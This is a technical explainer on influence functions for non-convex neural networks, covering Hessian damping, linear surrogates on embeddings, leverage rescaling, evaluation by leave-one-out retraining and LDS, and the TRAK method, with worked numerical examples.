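# Influence functions for non-convex neural networks: linear surrogates, Hessian damping and task-specific formulas

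## What an influence function computes and which of its assumptions neural networks violate

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if it were retrained without one of its training examples. The estimate uses only derivatives of the trained model, so it requires no retraining. Engineers use it to trace a wrong prediction back to the data behind it, or to find mislabelled examples in a set too large to read. Leave-one-out retraining gets the same information directly, by removing one example, training on the rest and comparing the two models. Doing this for every example in a training set of 50,000 images takes 50,000 training runs.

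Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimators that tolerate bad data. Frank Hampel introduced them in the late 1960s and early 1970s to measure how sensitive an estimator is to a small amount of contamination at a given point. In 1972, Jaeckel's "infinitesimal jackknife" gave a similar formula by slightly lowering an observation's weight, and from 1977 Cook developed measures of influence for linear regression. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to modern machine learning, including neural networks, although neural networks do not satisfy all the assumptions behind its derivation.

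### The derivation

Write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on the training example z. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ).

Now change the weight of a single example z by a small amount ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the minimiser of R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's own term in the average, which amounts to removing z. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

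∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Let Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂ be the shift in the parameters, and expand this condition around the old minimum θ̂:

∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at θ̂. Two terms drop out. The first, ∇R(θ̂), is zero because θ̂ minimises R. The product of ε∇²ℓ and Δ is of order ε², since Δ is itself of order ε. Solving what remains gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂), and setting ε = −1/n gives the estimated effect of removal on the parameters:

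θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

Usually nobody cares about the parameters as such. Let f be the measured quantity, any differentiable function of the parameters, most often the loss on one test example. The chain rule turns the parameter shift into a shift in f, and the result is the influence score:

(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

If f is a test loss, a positive score means that removing z would raise the loss, so z was helpful. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the score with this sign. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to z, which has the opposite sign and lacks the factor 1/n. The function f does not have to be a loss. *What Data Benefits My Classifier?* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses a fairness gap between two groups and the loss on adversarially perturbed inputs.

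The logistic regression that Koh and Liang work through makes the factors easier to read. With labels y of +1 or −1, inputs x, and σ for the logistic function, the score for a test loss is

(1/n) · y_test y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · σ(−y θᵀx) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x.

The factor σ(−yθᵀx) is large when the model fits the training example badly, so outliers get more influence. The matrix H⁻¹ is larger in directions where moving the parameters raises the training loss less. When Koh and Liang classified handwritten 1s and 7s, omitting H⁻¹ from the score made every training image with the test image's label appear helpful, because pixel values are never negative. Many of the harmful images in fact had that label.

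Forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. In practice, researchers use an iterative method such as conjugate gradients or LiSSA to compute H⁻¹∇f once per test example, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient.

### Ten labels

The smallest logistic regression has an intercept θ and no inputs, so it assigns every case the same probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) of a positive label. If eight of ten labels are positive, the best fit is p = 0.8, which gives θ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. With labels coded as 1 and 0, the gradient of the loss on a label y is p − y, which is −0.2 for a positive label and 0.8 for a negative one. The gradients sum to zero, as they must at a minimum, because 8(−0.2) + 2(0.8) = 0. Each label has second derivative p(1 − p)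 = 0.16, so their average, H, is also 0.16.

| Label removed | Estimated change in θ | Exact change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1/10)(−0.2)/0.16 = −0.125 | ln(7/2) − ln 4 = −0.134 |
| Negative | (1/10)(0.8)/0.16 = +0.5 | ln 8 − ln 4 = +0.693 |

The estimate is 6% too small for a typical label and 28% too small for an influential one. If f is the loss on a new positive label, whose gradient is −0.2, the scores are +0.025 for a positive training label and −0.100 for a negative one. The exact changes in loss are +0.028 and −0.105. The second score is this close partly by luck, because the formula underestimates the change in θ but also doesn't account for the loss flattening as θ grows, and the two errors nearly cancel.

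Part of the shortfall in θ arises because the Hessian still includes the curvature of the removed example. An example's leverage h is its share of the total curvature, here 0.1 for every label. A Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic fitted to the remaining data, excludes that share. This divides the estimate by 1 − h, raising it from 0.5 to 0.556. The rest of the shortfall comes from the change in curvature between the old and new minima, from 0.16 at p = 0.8 to 0.099 at p = 8/9. The quadratic fitted at the old minimum is therefore too steep, which makes the estimate too small.

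For linear regression, the exact effect of removing a training example has a closed form. If the example has residual e and leverage h, removing it raises its own squared error by e²(2h − h²)/(1 − h)², a formula that *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses as its reference point. The influence score for this increase is 2he². The approximation is tolerable at h = 0.1, where it gives 0.2e² and the true increase is 0.235e², but at h = 0.5 it gives only e² when the true increase is 3e².

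Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same bias at realistic sizes. They fitted logistic regressions to fixed features of images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and refitted. The ordinary influence estimate was typically too small, while dividing each example's contribution by 1 − h brought the predictions close to the truth. The two estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters or when regularisation was strong. These models are convex and were trained to their minimum, so some of the error that people attribute to neural networks would occur even without them.

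### What fails in a network

Koh and Liang assume that the average loss is twice-differentiable and strictly convex, and that the parameters minimise it. In their derivation, these assumptions make H positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero, so the inverse exists and the loss around θ̂ is bowl-shaped. The formula works well when the assumptions hold. In Koh and Liang's test on a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images of digits, the scores of the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining.

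To see what goes wrong otherwise, it helps to split the score along the eigenvectors of H. Each eigenvector vₖ is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue μₖ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The score is then

(1/n) Σₖ (vₖᵀ∇f)(vₖᵀ∇ℓ) / μₖ.

For a model with two parameters and 100 training examples, the Hessian might have eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. If the training and test gradients both have a component of 1 along each eigenvector, the score is (0.5 + 2)/100 = 0.025, which means the training example is helpful.

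**Negative eigenvalues.** Changing the eigenvalue 0.5 to −0.5 makes the score (0.5 − 2)/100 = −0.015, so the same example now looks harmful even though the gradients are unchanged. The inverse still exists and the formula still gives a score, but it now describes how a saddle point moves instead of a minimum. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that if training did end at a saddle, the sensitivity of the final parameters to an example's weight would grow without limit, so no finite score would be right. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, reports that the training Hessian of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, sometimes has negative eigenvalues.

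**Eigenvalues at or near zero.** If the 0.5 is changed to 0.001, the score rises to about 10, four hundred times its original value, and nearly all of it comes from a direction that the training data barely constrain. A small error in either gradient along that direction then outweighs the rest of the score. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the Hessian has no inverse. Papyan found a large concentration of eigenvalues at zero, with a few large outliers, and attributes the concentration to the network having 28 million parameters but only 50,000 training images. Some flat directions are built into the architecture. In a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's function unchanged.

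The pseudoinverse handles eigenvalues that are exactly zero by inverting only the nonzero ones and ignoring the flat directions. To justify this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiate through the steps of stochastic gradient descent and prove that, under certain conditions, the result converges to the pseudoinverse version of the formula plus a component in the flat directions. On a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the gradient of f had almost no component in those directions, so ignoring them lost little. But one of the conditions is that the nonzero eigenvalues stay well away from zero, which is less plausible for a network like VGG11 than for a small regression model. The pseudoinverse doesn't help when they are close to zero, since it still inverts an eigenvalue of 0.001 to 1,000.

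A non-convex loss can have many minima, so an influence estimate may not match the result of retraining even when H⁻¹ is well behaved. A convex loss has one minimum, which retraining reaches from any starting point. A network retrained from its original random initialisation (a cold start) can settle in a different minimum for reasons that have little to do with the missing example. Retraining from the already trained parameters (a warm start) is more likely to stay nearby. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a misconception that influence functions require convexity, because at any strict local minimum the formula predicts how that minimum shifts. This seems right, but retraining can still end in a different minimum. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work by Bae and colleagues for the point that initialisation affects the retrained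 parameters of a non-convex model more than the data change does.

**Early stopping.** The derivation dropped ∇R(θ̂) because it was zero, but networks rarely reach that point. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network for 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 still lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If a gradient g remains, a Newton step after changing the weight of z moves the parameters by roughly −H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ). The first term is the progress that training would have made anyway, and it is the same for every z. The influence score captures only the second term, so it can rank examples against one another even when it is far from the actual change in the model. Stopping early also affects the Hessian, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* is often singular or has negative eigenvalues away from the minimum.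 This brings back the problems described above.

Non-differentiability is a smaller problem. ReLU units and the hinge loss of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, both have a kink where the second derivative does not exist. When Koh and Liang set the derivatives at the hinge to zero, the scores considerably overestimated the effect of removal. They then computed the scores with a smoothed hinge, without changing the trained weights, and the correlation with retraining reached 0.95. That experiment used a linear model, so it does not show that smoothing works for deep networks.

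### Three remedies

Chhabra and colleagues list three ways to extend influence functions to non-convex models.

1. Fit a linear model as a surrogate on the network's embeddings, the vectors of activations that the network produces for its inputs, usually at the last hidden layer. The scores then come from the surrogate.
2. Add a damping term, a positive number λ added to every eigenvalue, large enough to make the Hessian positive definite.
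3. Derive a new formula, either for the specific task or by keeping second-order terms that the standard derivation drops.

A surrogate such as regularised logistic regression satisfies the assumptions, so the formula is justified for the surrogate. But the embeddings stay fixed, so the surrogate's scores leave out any effect an example had by shaping the network's features.

Damping still uses the whole network but changes the Hessian H by adding λ to each eigenvalue. In the two-parameter example with eigenvalues 2 and −0.5, λ = 1 turns them into 3 and 0.5, and the score is positive again, at 0.023. Zhu and Cangelosi combine damping with replacing H by the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the network's outputs. Because the matrix has changed, the damped score approximates the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of leave-one-out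 retraining.

A task-specific formula can fit its problem more closely than a linear surrogate or Hessian damping. But researchers have to check it case by case, because a derivation for one kind of model or measured quantity may not hold for another.

Chhabra and colleagues chose the surrogate for their own work. They call the applicability of influence functions in deep learning contentious and do not try to settle the question. The disagreement is partly about what should count as success.

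### Three yardsticks

**Correlation with leave-one-out retraining** is the most literal test. For a chosen test example, one removes training examples one at a time, retrains after each removal, and correlates the predicted changes in f with the actual ones. A high correlation does not mean that the sizes are right. In the ten-label example, the estimated and exact changes in θ have a correlation of 1 because there are only two distinct values, yet one of the estimates is 28% too small. A low correlation is hard to interpret because removing one example from a large set changes the model very little, while a new random seed may change it a lot. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute low correlations to this poor signal-to-noise ratio, and argue that an estimate should match the distribution of retrained models rather than any single one. Sindlinger and colleagues add that removing examples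 one at a time can miss effects that appear only when a group is removed.

**The linear datamodeling score (LDS)** enlarges the signal by removing many examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and it has become the standard measure. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each typically half of the full set, and train a new model on each. For every subset, they predict the new value of f by adding the scores of all the removed examples to the original value. They then compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual values across subsets, and average it over test examples. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses 50 subsets of half the data in its benchmarks. A good LDS means that the summed scores rank the subsets correctly, but it does not establish that any single score is accurate. It also applies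 a formula derived for infinitesimal changes to the removal of half the data.

The LDS also depends on how many models one trains per subset, because seed noise in the retrained outputs pulls the correlation towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) derive the size of this effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. If r is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and R is the number of seeds averaged over, then the observed correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + r/R). (They derive this for the Pearson correlation and then convert it to ranks.) Their median estimates of r are 3.43 for a ResNet-9 image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task. With r = 3.43, a flawless method would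 score only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. With r = 0.19, it would score 0.92 and 0.98. A difference between two papers' LDS values may therefore reflect the task or the number of seeds more than the method. Vary and colleagues show that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate r and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.

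Testing whether influence functions can find mislabelled data requires no leave-one-out retraining. The experimenter flips some training labels, ranks the examples by influence, and counts how many flipped labels appear near the top of the list. The usual ranking takes f to be the loss on the training example, so the score estimates how much that loss would rise if the model were trained without the example. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking emails in order of this score repaired the data faster than checking them in order of training loss, and both were faster than checking at random.

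This test is practical but loose. In the ten-label example, the self-scores are 0.4 for each negative label and 0.025 for each positive one, so the two negatives rank first whether they are errors or just in the minority. Ranking by training loss gives the same order. A method can find bad labels well by picking out examples that the model fits poorly, even if its predictions about retraining are far off.

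## Fitting a logistic regression to the network's embeddings

The surrogate strategy keeps the influence formula but applies it to a different model. Most network classifiers end in a linear layer, so one can treat the earlier layers as a fixed function φ that maps an input x to an embedding φ(x) of d numbers. Fitting a logistic regression to these embeddings is a convex problem. The procedure has five steps.

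1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run every training and test input through it and store the embeddings.
3. Fit an L2-regularised logistic regression to the training embeddings and their labels, and continue until the fit reaches its minimum.
4. Form the Hessian of that regression at the minimum and invert it.
5. Compute an influence score for every training example from the regression's gradients and the inverse Hessian.

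Write φᵢ for the embedding of training example i, yᵢ for its label (+1 or −1), w for the regression's weights and α for the strength of the regularisation. The regression minimises

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ wᵀφᵢ)) + (α/2)‖w‖².

With σ for the logistic function and pᵢ = σ(wᵀφᵢ), the gradient of one example's loss and the Hessian of the whole objective are

∇ℓᵢ = −σ(−yᵢ wᵀφᵢ) yᵢ φᵢ,

H = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ + αI.

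The penalty belongs to no single example, so it appears in H but not in ∇ℓᵢ.

To check that H is positive definite, take any nonzero direction v:

vᵀHv = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(vᵀφᵢ)² + α‖v‖² ≥ α‖v‖².

Every eigenvalue of H is therefore at least α. Without the penalty, vᵀHv would be zero for any v perpendicular to all the embeddings, and such directions always exist when d is larger than n. The penalty also guarantees that a minimum exists. If the network's last layer classifies the whole training set correctly, a plane separates the two classes of embeddings, and an unpenalised regression can keep lowering its loss by scaling up w.

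The term αI has the same form as damping, but it comes from the objective used to fit the model. H is therefore the true Hessian of that objective, and the derivation of the influence score applies unchanged.

The amount of computation now depends on the embedding dimension d instead of the network's millions of parameters. For 18,000 examples with 385 features, forming H takes about 2.7 billion operations and inverting it takes 57 million, which a laptop can manage. The computation grows with the number of classes, because a multi-class regression has one weight vector per class. The last layer of a ResNet50 image classifier with 100 classes has more than 200,000 weights, and its Hessian has over 40 billion entries. At that size one goes back to conjugate gradients, which need only products of H with a vector.

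### When the body of the network stays frozen

When only the top layer of a network is trained, as is common, the logistic regression is the trained model itself rather than a surrogate for it. For example, Koh and Liang froze all but the top layer of a pretrained Inception v3 image classifier and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. This is the same as training a logistic regression on the network's embeddings. Leave-one-out retraining would change only the top layer, and the influence score accounts for all of that layer's parameters.

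They compared this model with a support vector machine with a radial (RBF) kernel on the raw pixels. The test image was a fish that both models classified correctly. In the support vector machine, influence fell as pixel distance from the test image increased. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful, so the model behaved much like a nearest-neighbour rule. In the Inception model, influence had little to do with pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs.

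Koh and Liang also used the scores to attack the model, a more demanding test because each attack involved retraining the top layer. They differentiated the score with respect to the pixels of a training image, changed the image slightly in the direction that would raise the loss on a chosen test image, retrained, and repeated. The model had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped 335 of these predictions (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The pixel changes were smaller than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the embedding space, the same changes were about as large as the corresponding distance.

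Most of Chhabra and colleagues' experiments also belong here. One of their four datasets, Jigsaw Toxicity, consists of short texts labelled as toxic or not. They passed the texts through MiniLM, a small pretrained language model, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting embeddings. This regression is the classifier itself, so the influence scores are for the real model.

They use the scores mainly to trim the training data. They take f to be the loss on a validation set, delete the training examples with the most negative scores, up to 5% of the data, and train again. Accuracy hardly improved on most of the datasets. The exception was Bank, which records whether a bank's clients took up a deposit offer, where they report a 10% increase. They suspect the other regressions were already about as accurate as they could be. Trimming helped much more when f was a fairness gap or the loss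 on adversarially perturbed inputs.

The paper's best accuracy result is a Spearman correlation of 0.99 between predicted changes and those measured by leave-one-out retraining. The training set was 150 points drawn from two Gaussian clouds in the plane, and 125 of them were removed, one at a time. The model was a logistic regression on the raw coordinates, with no network involved, so the result confirms the formula for a small convex model but does not show whether a surrogate can stand in for a network.

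The speed advantage is easier to establish. Chhabra and colleagues compared the time needed to compute their scores with that of TMC-Shapley, which repeatedly retrains the model to measure each training example's average contribution to many subsets of the data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Influence scores | TMC-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 18,292 | 51 | 1.7 seconds | 11.2 hours |
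| CelebA | 62,497 | 39 | 2.3 seconds | over 96 hours |
| Adult | 30,162 | 102 | 4.1 seconds | over 96 hours |
| Jigsaw Toxicity | 18,000 | 385 | 85 seconds | over 96 hours |

The influence times rise in the same order as nd². The faster computation did not seem to reduce quality either. On 100 Bank examples, few enough to run both methods, trimming by influence gave better results than trimming by Shapley value, although this is a very small sample.

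### When the whole network learned from the data

A regression on the embeddings is a different model from the network if the training data also shaped the layers below the last one. Chhabra and colleagues cite *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) as the source of the surrogate strategy, but Li and Liu's method was slightly different because they didn't fit a separate regression. They trained two-layer neural networks on census and criminal-justice records and computed influence only for the weights of the last layer. They then used the scores to reweight the training examples and retrained only that layer, so "the convexity is guaranteed".

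Li and Liu retrain only the last layer, which is the kind of change the scores predict. Retraining the whole network would be a different kind of change, so the same scores might not predict its effects.

Chhabra and colleagues use the surrogate more loosely, to choose training data for a different model. In one appendix, that model is a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers. Trimming improved its accuracy, fairness and robustness on all four datasets, while deleting examples at random did not, and sometimes made things worse. In another appendix, they apply trimming to the language model BERT and call the results preliminary. In a separate experiment, they used a logistic regression to select data for a linear support vector machine. The data arrived in ten batches with a third of the labels flipped, and removing the worst-scoring 10% of each batch raised test accuracy on every dataset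 except Bank.

These results are good evidence that a surrogate can find examples worth deleting, but weak evidence that its scores are accurate. They compare trimmed training sets with untrimmed or randomly trimmed ones, rather than comparing the changes the scores predict with the actual changes. An example with a flipped label is likely to harm almost any classifier, so a surrogate can find it without closely resembling the network.

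### What frozen features leave out

Because last-layer scores ignore how an example affected the features during training, *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (2023) treats them only as a low-compute approximation to the full scores. The paper gives a theorem on when the approximation is good, in terms of the eigenvalues of the full network's Hessian.

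Some block-matrix algebra shows what goes missing. Split the network's parameters into the last-layer weights w and the weights u of all earlier layers. Let g_w and g_u be the two parts of the training example's gradient, and q_w and q_u the two parts of ∇f. The Hessian splits into blocks in the same way. If it is positive definite, the full influence score equals

(1/n) q_wᵀ H_ww⁻¹ g_w + (1/n) (q_u − H_uw H_ww⁻¹ q_w)ᵀ S⁻¹ (g_u − H_uw H_ww⁻¹ g_w),

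where S = H_uu − H_uw H_ww⁻¹ H_wu. The first term is the last-layer score. In the second, the factor g_u − H_uw H_ww⁻¹ g_w is the pull on the earlier layers that remains once the last layer has adjusted. A last-layer score is exact only if the second term vanishes. When f is the loss on the training example itself, the two bracketed factors are the same and the term cannot be negative, so the last-layer score can only be too small.

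That formula describes small changes around one minimum. Retraining from scratch can produce a much larger discrepancy. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, predicts wh, and is trained on squared error. Ninety-nine training examples have the input (1, 0), one has the input (0, 1), and every target is 1. The weights u₁ = u₂ = w = 1 fit all hundred examples, and every embedding h equals 1.

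Now remove the odd example and refit only w. The other 99 examples keep w at 1, so the prediction for the input (0, 1) is still 1, and removal appears to have no effect. But if the whole network trains again from a start with u₂ = 0, no remaining example has a nonzero x₂, and u₂ never moves. The prediction for (0, 1) is then 0. The frozen features had retained everything the network learned from the missing example. (A full-network influence score would also be zero here, because a perfectly fitted example has no gradient. Freezing the features is only one way to miss the effect.)

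Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found the same thing in a real network. They define the memorisation of a training example as how much including it in the training set raises the chance that a model labels it correctly. To estimate this for CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 ResNet50 networks on random subsets containing 70% of the training data. They then tried training one ResNet50 on all the data, keeping its embeddings, and fitting 4,000 linear classifiers to random subsets of them, which cut the training time by a factor of 720.

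The shortcut failed badly. Only 38 training images had a memorisation estimate above 0.25 with linear classifiers, compared with 18,099 with full networks. Test accuracy helps to explain the difference. The full networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3%, while the linear classifiers reached 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.9% of the network trained on all the data. Leaving 30% of the images out of the linear fit barely lowered accuracy because the embeddings already reflected those images.

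Effects on test images also changed. When Feldman and Zhang used the full networks, a training image with a large effect on a test image usually looked very similar to it. The linear classifiers still produced 457 high-influence pairs, but in most pairs the two images had no visible similarity. Feldman and Zhang refitted every classifier instead of using an influence formula, so none of this discrepancy comes from approximating the inverse Hessian or treating removal as infinitesimal. Even exact influence estimates for the linear classifier would differ from the full network's in this way.

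Searching for poisoned training examples with last-layer influence scores could also miss some attacks. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports that some attacks on a training set are clearly visible in the network's final layer, while others, against the same architecture and dataset, are visible only in the first.

Other evidence favours last-layer scores. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* uses them to predict how easily an attacker can tell that a given example was in the training set. It checks the predictions against attacks that train many networks, some with the example and some without. Across several datasets and architectures, scores from the last layer of a single network identified the most exposed examples better than the training loss or the size of the gradient did.

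The two findings are compatible. Feldman and Zhang counted effects above a fixed size, whereas the privacy test depends on how examples rank. Freezing the features can shrink nearly all the effects and still leave the most exposed examples at the top of the ranking. The privacy test also measures only an example's effect on its own loss, not its effects on other inputs, where Feldman and Zhang found many implausible pairs. Neither result therefore settles the question for test predictions.

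A second source of error is that the surrogate's predictions can differ from the network's even on the same embeddings. The gradient of a training example contains the factor σ(−y wᵀφ), the probability the model gives to the wrong label. If the network gives a training example's true label a probability of 0.999 and a more strongly regularised surrogate gives it 0.9, this factor is 0.001 in the network and 0.1 in the surrogate, so the example's gradient is a hundred times larger in the surrogate, relative to its embedding. If the surrogate misclassifies a test input that the network gets right, the scores explain a mistake that the network does not make.

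Comparing the two models' predictions before relying on the scores takes little compute, but the scores may still miss effects on the features even when the predictions agree closely. Li and Liu's approach avoids disagreement between the models by keeping the network's own last layer. However, those weights may not be at a minimum if training stopped early, whereas a separate regression can always be run to convergence.

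### Underestimation in high dimension

The underestimation seen in the ten-label example matters more for embeddings, because d is often large compared with n and this raises the leverages. Example i contributes cᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ to the summed Hessian nH, where cᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and its leverage is

hᵢ = cᵢ φᵢᵀ (nH)⁻¹ φᵢ.

Without regularisation, if H is invertible, the leverages of all n examples add up to d, so their average is d/n. In the ten-label example, the ten leverages of 0.1 add up to 1, the number of parameters. Regularisation lowers the total to Σₖ νₖ/(νₖ + α), where the νₖ are the eigenvalues of H without the penalty.

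The upper limit on average leverage varies widely across the datasets in Rubinstein and Hopkins. Their IMDB data has 40,000 film reviews with 512-dimensional embeddings, so the average leverage is at most 0.013. Their ESC-50 data has 1,600 sound recordings with embeddings of the same dimension, so the limit is 0.32. Their 1,800 images of dogs and fish have 2,048-dimensional Inception embeddings. Because this is more dimensions than examples, the leverages can come close to 1 when regularisation is weak.

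Rubinstein and Hopkins define the rescaled influence function by leaving the removed example out of the Hessian as well. This would seem to require a new inverse for every example, but for a logistic regression the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

(nH − cᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ φᵢ = (nH)⁻¹ φᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

Dividing by 1 − hᵢ is enough because the gradient ∇ℓᵢ is a multiple of φᵢ. The estimate for a group of removed examples is the sum of their rescaled estimates.

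In the ten-label example, the correction changes the estimate for a positive label from −0.125, which is 6% too small in magnitude, to −0.139, which is 4% too large. The corrected estimate for a negative label, +0.556, is still 20% too small, because rescaling by leverage cannot account for the change in curvature between the two minima.

The correction also explains why ordinary influence scores often correlate well with the results of retraining even when they are far too small. If all examples have similar leverage, the scores are too small by roughly the same factor, so their order is right, but the order can be wrong when leverages differ. Rubinstein and Hopkins saw this with embeddings of cat and dog images, where they chose the groups to remove in several ways. The ordinary estimates ranked the groups incorrectly, while the rescaled ones stayed accurate.

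They also tried a simple form of data poisoning. They added a mislabeled test image to the training set, trained a classifier to separate trucks from cars, and estimated how removing the image would change the prediction for it. The ordinary score tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled score was much closer. Rescaling still left some error on the ESC-50 recordings.

### Error bounds for the convex model

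For convex models, theory can say how large these errors should be. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyse a logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, where n is much larger than d² and than the square of the number of removed examples, k. For a random group of k examples, the typical error of a Newton step is of order

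kd/n²,

and the typical gap between the Newton step and the ordinary influence estimate is of order

(k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n²,

ignoring logarithmic factors.

For a single example, the error is d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for the influence estimate. Removing the example moves the parameters by about √d/n, so the relative errors are about √d/n and d/n respectively, the latter being the average leverage. With d = 100 and n = 100,000, these are roughly 0.01% and 0.1%, up to constants. Both are negligible, so rescaling is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile when d is a sizeable fraction of n, which is outside the range of the theorem, although Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the behaviour to change abruptly there.

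Earlier bounds were much too loose to explain these differences. They assumed that the curvature stays above some positive level for every w. In a logistic regression, the curvature of the loss approaches zero as w grows, so only the penalty keeps the total above that level, and the bounds grow as 1/α³. Since α is typically about d/n, the bounds get worse as the dataset grows. The newer analysis needs the loss to be strongly convex only in a neighbourhood of the Newton step.

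Large random groups need another correction because removing k of the n examples at random multiplies the total curvature by about (n − k)/n. Adding up single-example corrections ignores this change, so Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the sum by n/(n − k), which doubles it when half the data is removed. On logistic regressions fitted to frozen BERT embeddings of IMDB reviews, this version was about as accurate as a full Newton step and clearly more accurate than the singly rescaled version for large groups. The extra factor doesn't affect the LDS when all subsets are the same size, as they usually are, because the LDS depends only on how the subsets are ranked.

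There is also sampling error, since a different training set from the same source would give the same example a different score. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence Diagnostics under Self-concordance*, bound the distance between an example's estimated effect on the parameters and the value it would have with unlimited data. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the squared error is at most

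p⋆²/(μ⋆ n).

Here μ⋆ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian with unlimited data, and p⋆ is an effective dimension, equal to the number of parameters if the logistic model is correct. Doubling the embedding dimension can therefore require four times as much data for the same guarantee. It can require even more if the new dimensions nearly duplicate the old ones, because that makes μ⋆ small.

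## Linear surrogates built from the network's gradients

A logistic regression on the embeddings leaves out every layer below the last. A linear model can cover all the layers if its features are gradients instead of activations. Let f(z, θ) be a single number that the network outputs for example z, and let g(z) = ∇f(z, θ̂) be its gradient with respect to all the parameters. To first order around the trained parameters,

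f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ̂) + g(z)ᵀ(θ − θ̂).

The right-hand side is linear in θ. If the training loss is convex in f, as squared error and cross-entropy are, fitting this linearised model is a convex problem with one feature per network parameter. The Hessian of this problem is the Gauss–Newton Hessian of the original network.

The embedding is one part of g(z), because it is the derivative of the output with respect to the last-layer weights. The other parts can distinguish examples that have the same embedding, as in the previous section's network with one hidden unit, whose output is w(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂). All hundred training examples have the same embedding, but with every weight at 1, the gradient with respect to (w, u₁, u₂) is (1, 1, 0) for ninety-nine of them and (1, 0, 1) for the odd one. Under squared error, the odd example's leverage is 0.01 with the embedding as the only feature and 1 with the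 gradients, because no other example has a nonzero third component. A Newton step on the embedding misses the effect of removing the odd example. A Newton step on the gradients gives 0/0, which is more accurate, since the remaining data do not determine the prediction for (0, 1).

### TRAK step by step

The best-known method of this kind is TRAK, from the 2023 paper that also introduced the LDS. The derivation in *TRAK* starts with the choice of output. If p(z, θ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the output is

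f(z, θ) = log[p/(1 − p)].

The cross-entropy loss −log p then equals log(1 + e^−f), the logistic loss for a label of +1. Even a problem with 1,000 classes therefore becomes one binary logistic regression. Its inputs are the gradients gᵢ, every label is +1, and each example has a fixed offset f(zᵢ, θ̂) − gᵢᵀθ̂. Linearising the loss itself would work less well because it is a strongly curved function of f.

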